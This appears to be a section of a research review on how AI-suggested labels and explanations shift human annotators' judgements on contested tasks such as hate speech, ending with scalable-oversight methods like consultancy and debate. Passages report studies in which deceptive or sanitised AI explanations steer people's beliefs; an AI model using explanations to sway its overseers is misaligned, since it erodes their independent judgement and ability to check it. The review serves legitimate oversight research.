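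The annotators' performance on check questions did not change significantly, and about 12% of their answers were wrong overall. The researchers had picked questions on which nearly everyone in the trial run agreed, so a pass shows that the annotator was reading and had grasped the basics, but it is weak evidence of how well they understood excerpts that people read differently. Annotators became more confident without any measured gain in understanding, so a developer who asks them how sure they are could mistake a label they took from the suggestion for a firmly held view.

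### Wrong suggestions on a task with known answers

Deference is easier to recognise when the researcher knows that the suggestion is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task for which experts had already established the correct answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment when discussing the effort of correcting an AI. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. The researchers used only the remaining seven for scoring, and four of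 those were wrong.

People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, errors they could see by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught only 31% of errors in which the figure was in the table but broke one of the written rules about what counts.

The rule-based errors are the closest thing in this experiment to a mislabelled comment. Suppose an AI labels the bus comment "hateful" under a guideline that exempts complaints about numbers. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the annotator can notice the mistake only by applying the rule afresh. But deference may not be the main reason for the 31%. For one company, BlackBerry, the AI's suggestion was right, but only someone who knew two ways of accounting for purchased electricity could tell, and just 21% of participants answered correctly. Most wrongly rejected the suggestion, apparently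 because they didn't understand the rules. Accuracy was also very low on only two of the ten tables, so the rates may largely reflect a couple of awkward examples.

Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They marked fewer suggestions as wrong than the other half, so they missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), a statistically significant difference, but accuracy did not differ in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent. So extra effort discourages people from overruling an AI, but there is no evidence from this experiment that it lowered overall accuracy. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that nobody makes more work for themselves by disagreeing.

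Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. About 1,200 participants had answered a short survey about AI a week or more earlier. Those who liked AI and automation missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall but rejected more correct suggestions. A project labelling emissions data could therefore recruit more sceptics, but this would be risky for hate speech, because people who distrust AI may also differ from others in what they find hateful. A suggestion might then move the labels of some social groups more than those of others, and the final dataset would understate the views of the more trusting groups.

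The researchers offered half the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus did not clearly improve accuracy, perhaps because it was too small or because people were already trying their best. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people noticeably better at catching later ones. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

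This experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. It can show which errors remain after human review, but some people who accepted a wrong figure might have chosen it unaided. The MIT experiment had an unaided group but no correct answers to check against.

### Experts, and a warning

Suggested labels may sway experts as well as crowdworkers who are new to a codebook. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, tested this with four specialists in international policy, who labelled the topics in transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's labels already on it. Their average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its labels. On all four transcripts, the specialist who saw the labels agreed with GPT-4 more than the one who did not.

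They also worked faster with the labels, at 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them. These speeds cover only three of the four specialists, because the other was interrupted. The difference in agreement has a very small p-value, but the calculation treats every paragraph as an independent observation even though all the annotations came from the same four people, so the consistent direction of the difference is more persuasive than the p-value.

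The specialists had to agree on topics before labelling anything, and the AI seems to have influenced that step too. A pair who worked without it listed 27 topics, many of them specific to the interviews. The other pair started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended with 12, mostly by merging and deleting its topics and rarely by adding their own. When all four met to agree on a final list of 20, they included five topics that GPT-4 had missed. One was policing and surveillance, which they defended strongly although it took up little of the transcripts. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, that topic might never have come up. The same could happen to a developer who asks an AI to draft the list of harms for a guideline, because annotators can't select a harm that isn't listed.

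In one study, analysts agreed with an AI's suggested labels almost as often when they had been warned about anchoring as when they had not. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, had six analysts label topics in improvement plans by school principals in Missouri. Each analyst labelled some plans alone, some with an AI's suggestions, and some with suggestions plus an instruction to treat them sceptically because of anchoring. The analysts agreed with the AI on 54.6% of labels when they worked alone, 73.4% when they saw its suggestions, and 71.4% when they had also read the warning. Agreement between analysts, measured by kappa, was 0.57, 0.71 and 0.69 respectively.

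The warning therefore left nearly all of the gap in place. Its effect may have been slightly larger than those figures indicate, because every analyst reached the warning last. If practice with the topics brings people closer to the AI's reading, it would have hidden some of the effect. The analysts also worked fastest after the warning, at about 90 words a minute compared with 74 when they worked alone. Practice could explain this too, but the faster pace gives little reason to think they were weighing each suggestion more carefully.

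Akter and colleagues also found that the frequency of each of the 13 topics did not differ significantly between conditions, and they conclude that the analysts were not relying on the AI too heavily. That conclusion seems too strong, because analysts could adopt the AI's labels without changing the totals. Suppose an analyst working alone would find "attendance" in paragraphs 1 to 10, while the AI finds it in paragraphs 6 to 15. If the analyst adopts all the AI's answers, the total is still ten, but five paragraphs have lost the label and five others have gained it. The study was also small, and for several of the most common topics even a shift of ten percentage points would not have been statistically significant. A stable total might be enough for a researcher who wants to know how often principals mention attendance, but when a website uses labels to remove comments, it does not protect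 a person whose comment is removed in place of someone else's.

Of these experiments, *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a contested subject. It asked annotators how concerned the writers of social media comments were about housing, and what the writers blamed for making it unaffordable. The annotators labelled one set of comments unaided, then corrected an AI's labels on another set. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and both the mix of labels and the combinations in which they appeared changed significantly. The AI's own labels showed no similar shift between the two sets, so the change was probably not just due to differences between the comments. Practice could explain some of the extra agreement, but it is a less obvious reason for the mix of labels to change.

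Francis and colleagues describe the result as an erosion of human subjectivity. That is a loss if the annotators are there, in Coyne's terms, to supply evidence of how people read such comments. It matters less if they are there only to extend a company's policy and converge on its rules.

### Results that seem to show no effect

Several groups have looked for this kind of influence and found little. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, built a hate speech dataset from posts whose text and picture may be harmless separately but hateful together. Their annotators, ten graduate students in three-person teams, saw an AI's label and explanation for the text and the picture separately, then judged the whole post. To check for anchoring, the researchers had the same annotators label 500 new posts without these hints. Agreement (kappa) was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without,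 and the researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible effect.

Hints can shift annotators' labels in the same direction without changing how often the annotators agree with each other. If a hint had persuaded two of the six annotators who passed the bus comment to call it hateful, 21 of the 45 pairs would still have agreed, but the majority label would have changed to hateful. To detect such a shift, the researchers would have to compare the labels themselves, ideally for the same posts with and without hints.

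Their second comparison is weaker still. Kappa was 0.94 in both settings after filtering, but the filter removed posts with no clear majority label and posts whose majority label did not match the intended one. This filtering would raise agreement whether or not the annotators had seen a hint.

Sun and colleagues' hints labelled parts of a post, while the annotators had to judge the whole. In the hardest posts, the labels for the parts were misleading about the whole, so annotators could not do the task well by copying them. People may keep more of their own judgement when an AI comments on the parts and leaves the verdict to them. The experiment is compatible with that idea but cannot establish it.

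*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller check from a project that labelled Polish texts for 24 emotions and other reactions they might provoke. Two annotators corrected an AI's labels on 40 texts, and agreed with each other and with the AI between 70% and 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the AI's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. They went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts. The time saved is a point in favour of suggestions. It differs from the MIT result, perhaps because the annotators had 24 yes-or-no questions to answer about each text and could leave most of the AI's answers alone. But a slight fall in agreement between two people is almost no evidence of how much the AI's labels influenced them.

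*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) offers contrary evidence, because annotators used a wider variety of labels when they corrected a machine's suggestions than when they worked by hand. The task was to match words to "frames", the background scenes that give the words their meaning. The same sale, for instance, can be framed as buying or selling, depending on whose side the sentence takes. The annotators had over 1,400 frames to choose from, and more than one was often defensible. Five trained annotators labelled sentences from Brazilian television news by hand, then corrected machine labels on sentences they had not seen before. Documents averaged 67.9 different frames when labelled by hand, 52.7 when labelled by the machine alone, and 80.9 when people corrected the machine. The annotators accepted only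 6.6% of the machine's suggestions unchanged.

On these figures, annotators did not use a narrower range of frames when they saw suggestions from a machine with a narrow range. However, some of the increase comes from people labelling more sentences when they had suggestions. For one document, the hand-labelled version covers 3 sentences and the corrected version covers 20. Without that document, the averages are 73.0 by hand and 80.7 with suggestions. The number of frames per sentence was almost the same, at 3.80 by hand and 3.74 with suggestions.

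Variety within a document is also different from disagreement between people. Five annotators could all use a rich set of frames and still choose the same frame for each word. Belcavello and colleagues did not test for that, but they did compare the meaning of the labelled sentences across the three methods, on a scale where 1 means identical. The hand-made labels scored 0.63 against the machine's, while the corrected labels scored 0.78. So the annotators ended up closer to the machine when they corrected its labels, even though they changed or deleted most of them. Many of their changes added details the machine had left out, which an annotator can do while keeping the suggested frame.

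This study suggests that showing annotators a label is less dangerous under some conditions. The annotators were trained, had a very large set of labels, and worked with a tool whose output was visibly incomplete, so they had to engage with nearly every suggestion. A hate speech annotator who sees one plausible word and chooses between two buttons works under very different conditions.

### The arithmetic of a shared suggestion

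A simple model shows why even modest deference matters when everyone sees the same suggestion. Let p be the share of annotators who would label a comment "hateful" unaided. The AI suggests "hateful", and a share a of the annotators adopt its answer, whatever they would otherwise have said. The rest decide as before. The new share is

a + (1 − a)p.

For the bus comment, p is 0.4. If half the annotators adopt the suggestion, the share who choose "hateful" rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the AI had suggested "not hateful" and half had adopted that, the share would have fallen to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

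Most projects use small panels and keep the majority label. If each member of a panel of five says "hateful" with probability q, the chance that at least three do so is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

This probability is 32% when q is 0.4, 84% when q is 0.7, and 6% when q is 0.2. The label that enters the dataset then depends far more on the AI's suggestion than on which five people were on the panel.

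Recruiting more annotators is the usual remedy for unreliable labels, but here it makes the problem worse:

| Panel size | Chance of a "hateful" majority with no suggestion | If the AI suggests "hateful" | If the AI suggests "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 84% | 6% |
| 25 | 15% | 98% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 2% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A large panel averages out the mistakes that annotators make independently. But showing them all the same suggested label pushes them in the same direction, so a larger panel only measures the shifted opinion more precisely.

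The expected majority changes when a + (1 − a)p is greater than one half, so a must exceed (0.5 − p)/(1 − p). For the bus comment, that is 0.1/0.6, so more than one annotator in six would have to adopt the suggestion. If only 10% of people would have called a comment hateful unaided, more than 44% would have to adopt it. An AI can therefore change the majority most easily on comments where people are most evenly divided.

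The same model shows how suggestions can raise measured agreement even when they contain no information. If every comment in a dataset divides people like the bus comment, with each annotator saying "hateful" 40% of the time at random, pairs agree 52% of the time. That is exactly as often as chance predicts, so kappa is 0. Now suppose the AI chooses its suggestions by tossing a coin, and half the annotators adopt each one. On half the comments, the share saying "hateful" rises to 70% and pairs agree 58% of the time. On the other half, the share falls to 20% and pairs agree 68% of the time. Average agreement is now 63%, chance agreement is 50.5%, and kappa is about 0.25. Anyone relying on kappa would wrongly conclude that the labels had become more reliable. A real AI system does better than a coin, so some of the rise in kappa among the Missouri analysts may reflect better labels, but the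 rise alone cannot show how much.

The model assumes that people who adopt the suggestion are a random cross-section of the annotators, but they may not be. If everyone who defers would have said "hateful" anyway, nothing changes. If they would all have said "not hateful", one annotator in ten is enough to change the majority on the bus comment. Some annotators may also do the opposite of what the AI suggests. If a tenth do this while half still adopt the suggestion, the share who choose "hateful" is 0.66 instead of 0.7. The value of a will differ between projects and probably between comments, so a developer has to estimate it by collecting some blind labels.

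A simple way to stop a shared suggestion from deciding the majority is to show "hateful" to a random half of the annotators and "not hateful" to the other half. If people adopt both suggestions equally often, the expected share of "hateful" labels is a/2 + (1 − a)p, or 0.45 for the bus comment when a is one half. The expected share for a minority view never exceeds 50%, however many people defer. But this method makes annotators look more divided than they are. A comment that only 5% of people would have called hateful would get 27.5%, unless annotators rejected plainly absurd suggestions more often.

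## Showing annotators an explanation

An explanation could make a suggested label easier to reject, because it gives the annotator reasoning to check, but it could also persuade the annotator to accept the label. Experiments have found both effects, and the result depends largely on whether a written rule settles how the category applies.

### What an explanation can do

Suppose an AI system labels the bus comment "hateful" and adds: "The writer calls the newcomers 'them' and resents hearing their languages. Resenting a group's presence is a form of hatred." This explanation could affect an annotator in four ways.

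An explanation could point to evidence the annotator overlooked. Someone reading quickly may have missed the word "them" or taken the line about English as a joke. Annotators can reread the words and decide how much they matter, so this help is useful however they define hatred.

The explanation also includes an interpretation of the concept. Its last sentence is a claim about what counts as hatred, which people could dispute even if nobody had written the bus comment.

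An explanation could make the AI seem competent. If the explanation is fluent and specific, an annotator may assume that the AI understood the comment and trust the label without weighing the argument.

Lastly, the explanation gives the annotator a ready justification. Someone who is unsure, or wants to get to the next comment, can choose "hateful" and know what to say if a supervisor asks why.

Showing annotators an AI's interpretation does little harm when a written rule defines the concept. If the guideline exempts complaints about a group's numbers, an explanation that cites this rule helps a new annotator learn it. If the explanation is instead that resenting a group's presence is hatred, the annotator can check the guideline and see that it has no such rule.

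In a descriptive task, the annotator has nothing to check the AI's claim against. The developer wants to know whether people find the comment hateful, which depends largely on whether they think resenting a group's presence amounts to hatred. The AI has answered that question for them. An annotator who accepts its answer and labels the comment "hateful" has reasoned correctly, but the developer has learned what the AI counts as hatred rather than what the annotator would have counted as hatred without the AI.

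If a quarter of annotators accept the AI's reading, the expected share who call the bus comment hateful rises from 0.4 to 0.55, by the same arithmetic as for a shared suggestion. A reading also affects more comments than a suggested label does, because the same annotators may then apply it to every similar complaint in the dataset, including those for which they see no AI output. The reading may even result from how the developer happened to word the prompt. Researchers at Caltech found that models labelled fewer examples as toxic when given a narrow definition and more when given a broad one, even if the definition was wrong for the task.

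### Moderation under a written policy

The best results for explanations come from experiments in which a policy fixed the right answer. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowdworkers to moderate 30 social media posts on a four-point scale from "allow" to "block". Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. One group saw only the posts. A second also saw the name of the social group each post targeted. A third saw a machine's explanation of the stereotype each post implied, and a fourth saw similar explanations written by two of the researchers. For the bus comment, an explanation might read: "Targeted group: immigrants. Implies that immigrants are taking over the town."

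On the subtly toxic posts, people chose the right option 44.1% of the time without explanations, 46.5% with the machine's explanations and 51.3% with the researchers'. On the harmless posts that looked toxic, the researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, while the machine's lowered it by 2.1. Over all 30 posts, people were right 61.8% of the time with or without the machine's explanations. Explanations of either kind added four or five seconds to a median labelling time of about 11 seconds.

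GPT-3.5 wrote the machine explanations, and it explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly. It described one of the other four, a joke implying that people in Alabama marry their relatives, as a harmless joke about two websites. Only 40% of the people who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation.

Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but the 7.2-point gain is still hard to interpret. The team that wrote the explanations had also selected the posts and knew the answers. When an explanation listed the targeted group as "N/A", it largely revealed that the post was harmless, so some of the gain may have come from seeing a correct label. The researchers had also chosen hard posts that they thought had one clear answer, but more liberal participants were still more accurate than conservative ones on all three sets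 of posts, possibly because the answer key reflected a view of toxicity that conservatives were less likely to share.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested whether explanations help moderators work faster. Twenty-five professional moderators at Snapchat judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the relevant words. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, one tag would mark "immigrants" as the target and another would mark the comparison as dehumanising. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time. The policy rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt.

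Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on posts to which the researchers had deliberately attached a wrong explanation. These moderators had experience with the platform's policy, which the researchers assumed gave one correct decision for each post. Someone with a policy in mind can check a tag such as "dehumanising comparison" almost at a glance. But when annotators are asked what they themselves find hateful, tagging "four hundred of them" as dehumanising takes a side in the dispute.

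*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), a successor to both experiments, found a larger gain in accuracy. Its 100 participants, recruited online, each moderated about 63 posts. Those who saw highlights marking a hostile intent, such as a threat or derogation, were right 79% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no highlights and 66% for those who saw random ones. Accuracy was 68% when the highlights marked only the names of social groups. Decisions took about 33 seconds with the intent highlights and 27 seconds with none.

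The random highlights show that colouring words does not help by itself. But moderators can also see from a tag such as "threat" which answer the system favours, so the 12-point gain combines the effects of the reason and the label. The researchers kept only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed before the experiment, so a comment that divides people four to six would probably have been excluded.

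### Explanations of wrong answers

Explanations may not help people notice when the AI is wrong. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation in a fact-checking tool with 406 participants, including crowdworkers and journalists. Participants found the tool clearer and more useful with explanations, but their performance did not consistently improve, and the explanations could make them overconfident. Annotators could therefore tell a developer that explanations help even when their labels are no better.

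*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations affect people's use of AI predictions. It gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate, because they followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

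Making the explanation extremely persuasive did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language. The comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. But participants learned the correct answer after every decision, so they had a fair chance to find out how reliable the AI was, whereas annotators labelling a contested concept never get that feedback. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and others, in which people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they saw its explanations. This fits the idea that explanations make an AI seem competent.

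Researchers at the AI company Megagon Labs got a more favourable result. One group of annotators saw no AI output, one saw only a label, and one saw a label with an explanation. On an inference task like the one in VariErr, the group that saw labels with explanations was the most accurate. Wrong labels lowered accuracy, but adding an explanation to a wrong label did not lower it further. On a second task, identifying the stance a text takes, the three groups did not differ significantly. The results may differ from those of Marusich and colleagues because an annotator can check an explanation of an inference against the two sentences on the screen, whereas nothing in a student's profile shows whether the student passed.

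Judging new ideas is closer to a contested task, since screeners can reasonably want different things from an idea. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations with no AI, with AI recommendations alone, or with recommendations and written reasons. Both kinds of AI help improved decisions, but adding written reasons did not improve them further. The reasons did make people follow the AI more, especially when it recommended rejection. According to a report on a later version of the study, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, this led screeners to reject substantially more ideas they should have kept.

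Explanations can also give people grounds to overrule an AI. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and saw an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. They were more likely to override its recommendation when an explanation showed that it had penalised non-White or female borrowers. Similarly, an annotator who sees that the AI counts any complaint about language as hatred may reject that view and be warier of the AI's later labels. But when participants' bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Annotators paid by the comment may have a similar reason not to read explanations.

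### Reasons for a contested label

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, studied a task much closer to labelling hate speech. They asked 124 crowdworkers whether short news excerpts leaned left, right or centre. Each person judged three excerpts alone, then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and judged them again. Half the participants saw a one-sentence explanation, and half saw one with three points.

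Participants switched to GPT-4o's label much more often when they saw longer explanations. Those who saw three points switched in 32 of the 76 cases where they had initially disagreed with GPT-4o (42%), while those who saw one sentence switched in 10 of 68 (15%). Only three of the 228 judgements that already matched GPT-4o's label changed.

The only reference labels were the political leanings that a media-rating site had assigned to each publisher, and GPT-4o matched these on about half the excerpts. Participants' average confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, and the increase was the same whether or not GPT-4o matched the reference label. Agreement among participants also rose, from an alpha of 0.18 to 0.28. As with suggested labels, a developer who looked only at confidence and agreement would conclude that the AI had improved the data.

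Some participants seem to have used the explanation to find evidence. One had first thought that the phrase "horrors of slavery" made an excerpt left-leaning, but reread the excerpt and decided it was mostly objective. Another wrote, "Now that I see its perspective, the reasoning makes sense," which sounds more like accepting the AI's reading. The researchers classified 119 of the participants' 372 comments on the AI's answers as giving reasons similar to the AI's. Because participants commented after reading the explanation, nobody can tell how many had already thought of those reasons and how many borrowed them as a justification.

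Participants switched their judgements more often with long explanations than with short ones, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Only 51 judgements changed, and the estimates are compatible with anything from a modest effect to a very large one. GPT-4o wrote the long and short explanations in separate runs and gave different labels for 8 of the 60 excerpts, although the result held when the researchers left those out. A larger problem is that every participant saw a label, and the experiment doesn't show how many would have switched after seeing the label alone.

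### Answering first

An answer-first interface, like the one in *WhoSaidIt*, reveals the AI's output only after the annotator has chosen a label, so the developer can see who changed their mind. Wang and colleagues found that 61% of first judgements matched the AI, compared with 72% of final judgements. They could not have measured this change without recording the first answers.

But people may still switch to the AI's answer after giving their own. Participants in this experiment did so in 42 of the 144 cases where the two differed (29%). Some might have changed their answers just from rereading the excerpt, and the experiment had no group that reread it without AI help to check this. But rereading does not explain why so many of the changes went to the AI's label. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it cannot show how many more people would have followed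 the AI if they had not answered first.

Research on advice gives some reason to expect that people are less swayed by an AI's explanation if they answer before seeing it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, note that people who have made an estimate tend to stick to it too closely when they receive advice. That helps a developer who wants independent opinions, but it is a drawback when the explanation points to something the annotator missed. The annotator also has to judge each excerpt twice. Reading the AI's output and answering again took participants 81 seconds on average with the short explanations and 97 with the long ones, for excerpts of about 77 words.

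Over a long project, the answers annotators give before seeing the AI's output may also stop being fully independent. Wang and colleagues' participants judged only three excerpts each. An annotator who labels 500 comments may learn the AI's reading of "hateful" from the first 20 explanations and apply it to later comments before seeing the AI's output for them. To measure this drift, a developer could show some annotators no explanations and compare their labels with the first answers of the others.

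### Separating the label from the reasons

No published experiment appears to vary the label and the explanation separately on a contested category such as hate speech. The nearest is Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's study of a moral dilemma. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, everyone read advice that ChatGPT had written, either for or against pushing. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw an argument supporting it. Half were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and the rest that it came from a moral advisor.

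| Advice from ChatGPT | Said pushing is right, with an argument | Said pushing is right, without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| For pushing | 70% | 77% |
| Against pushing | 27% | 23% |

The direction of the advice changed the result by 43 percentage points when it came with an argument and by 54 when it did not. This difference was not statistically significant, and the results were similar when the advice supposedly came from a moral advisor. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the argument's effect on the gap was between a 25-point decrease and a 3-point increase, so ChatGPT's argument is unlikely to have made its advice much more influential.

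People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible when it came with an argument (4.3 out of 6) than when it did not (3.5). Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and that people rationalise their choice afterwards. On that account, the argument mainly gives them a ready justification. But the study's participants each made a single decision about one extreme case, and the argument always supported the recommendation. An annotator applies the same concept to hundreds of comments, so a persuasive definition has more chance to affect their decisions.

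A better experiment would give annotators comments that divide people, like the one about the bus. It would randomly vary the label they see (none, "hateful" or "not hateful") and, separately, the reasons they see (none, or reasons for one answer or the other). Some reasons would only point to words in the comment, while others would include a claim about what hatred is. Everyone would then label more comments without help.

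Without such an experiment, nobody knows how much of the shift in contested labels comes from the reasons and how much from the label shown with them. It is also unknown whether annotators would be freer to disagree if they saw reasons without a label, or whether they keep using an AI's definition after the explanations stop.

### How far persuasion research applies

Research on persuasion shows that an AI's arguments can change people's opinions, but the results do not transfer directly to labelling. Marusich and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. In one, by Salvi and others, GPT-4 was more persuasive in conversation than a person. In the other, by Danry and others, deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

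A chatbot can respond to a person's particular objections, while an annotator usually sees a fixed explanation of a sentence or two. That should make annotators harder to persuade. But some annotators may have no opinion of the bus comment until someone asks, and they may be easier to persuade than people with settled opinions, even with a much weaker argument.

An explanation read seconds before labelling can also change the label, and therefore the dataset, without changing the annotator's opinion. A test that found no lasting change in annotators' beliefs about immigration would not show that their labels were independent.

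### Explanations that avoid the offensive part

Most of these experiments assume that an AI's explanation states its reasons plainly. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, found that common reward models favour explanations that don't state their reasons plainly. They had four language models write three versions of an explanation for each of about 31,000 social media posts. The models wrote the first version from the post alone. For the second, they were also told whether people had rated the post offensive. For the third, they were given human annotators' descriptions of the group the post targeted and the stereotype it implied.

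Two general-purpose reward models, trained largely to promote safety, scored the third version above the second in only 28% and 23% of comparisons. Sanitised explanations received 37% higher rewards on average. Crowdworkers, by contrast, slightly preferred the third version when they ranked the explanations for 200 posts by how faithfully they explained the post. For offensive posts, they preferred it to the second 59% of the time. The researchers discarded many of the crowdworkers' answers for poor quality.

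If a developer trains an explaining model with such rewards, annotators may see a vague explanation of the bus comment, such as "this may be insensitive to some communities". A fuller explanation, such as "this implies that people who speak other languages do not belong in the town", is more useful because an annotator can check it against the comment and disagree with it. The vague one still signals that something is wrong but gives the annotator little to dispute. Vecchi and colleagues did not test how either kind affects people's labels.

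They describe the fuller explanations as more faithful to the post, which is reasonable when everyone sees the stereotype. With the bus comment, people disagree partly about whether the writer meant that newcomers do not belong. The fuller explanation is more explicit but still gives only one interpretation, so a reward model that scored it higher would be favouring that interpretation.

### The same label for different reasons

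People who choose the same label may have different reasons for it, and a single explanation can hide that. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two datasets in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. In one, two experts labelled 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. They agreed more on whether a comment was offensive (alpha 0.75) than on which words made it offensive (0.62). In the other, HateXplain, annotators agreed more on the words (0.49) than on the labels (0.42).

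These scores cover all the annotators, not just those who agreed on a label, so they do not directly show how often people agree on a label but differ over the reasons. Muhumuza and colleagues measured this more directly, using the HateXplain posts that divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive". On average, pairs of annotators who chose the same label had 57% of their highlighted words in common, and pairs who chose different labels had 59%, a difference that was not significant. On these posts, then, agreement on the label was almost no help in predicting whether two people had highlighted the same words.

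Highlighted words are only a rough guide to reasons, since two people can highlight "them" and object to different things. Suppose that two of the four annotators who called the bus comment hateful objected to "them" because it treats newcomers as an undifferentiated group, and the other two objected to the complaint about language. If a later comment said "I like the Syrian family next door, but people should speak English on the bus," the first pair might well call it acceptable, while the second pair would probably call it hateful.

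If the AI's explanation mentions only "them" and all four annotators approve it, the soft label for the bus comment is still 0.4, but the dataset records only one of the annotators' two reasons. The developer would be surprised when the four split over the later comment. The dataset would keep both reasons if annotators highlighted the words that matter, or wrote a short reason, before seeing the AI's explanation.

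## Showing arguments for both sides

A single explanation gives annotators one reading of the bus comment, so an obvious remedy is to have a second AI system argue for the other label. Researchers in scalable oversight have studied this idea since 2018. Nearly all their experiments use questions with known answers, which makes the results easy to score but hard to apply to comments that people interpret differently.

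### How consultancy and debate work

In consultancy, researchers assign one AI system, the consultant, an answer to defend, usually at random, so it argues for the wrong answer about half the time. A human judge reads its case, asks it questions and chooses an answer. A consultant assigned "hateful" for the bus comment makes the strongest case it can for that label, and would have argued just as hard for "not hateful".

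In open consultancy, the AI chooses which side to argue for. This is much closer to everyday co-annotation, since a suggested label with an explanation is in effect a one-turn open consultancy. *Confirmation bias* uses the weaker of two definitions of the term, in which the AI simply argues for the answer it selects, and notes that the original, stronger version would be harder for other methods to beat.

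The choice of baseline matters because a method can beat ordinary consultancy and still be no better than trusting the AI. A judge who believes everything an ordinary consultant writes will score about 50%, while one who believes an open consultant will score as well as the AI does. *Confirmation bias* reports that there was no known published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

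Debate goes back to *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who describe it as a game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system wins and the other loses, and training rewards each for winning.

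"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. Because each system picks its strongest reply, the exchange follows one line of argument to a point that the judge can assess, without a full list of reasons for and against each place.

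In theory, a short debate could settle a question too large for the judge to settle alone. Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory. A judge who can only check a proposed answer in a reasonable time can settle the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in the much larger class PSPACE, which includes working out who wins a long board game if both players play perfectly. Irving and colleagues don't expect real systems to reach that limit.

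The argument for showing both sides assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Most experiments test this by assigning each debater a side, so one has to defend the wrong answer.

### What "better" means without a correct answer

Theorists don't rule out debate for subjective tasks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) cites the subjectivity of many tasks as a reason for people to check AI outputs. But Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. In their cat-and-dog game, the judge can't see the picture, and a debater can expose a lie by revealing a single pixel. An annotator can already see every word of the bus comment, so a debater has no hidden text to reveal.

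Suppose one AI system argues that the comment is hateful because the writer resents hearing other languages, and the other replies that the writer is angry at not being consulted. The first objects that this doesn't explain why the writer mentions languages, and the second answers that people may regret losing a town's common language without hating anyone. The debate has narrowed to one point, as the theory predicts, but the ten annotators already disagreed about that point, and neither system has told a lie that the other could refute.

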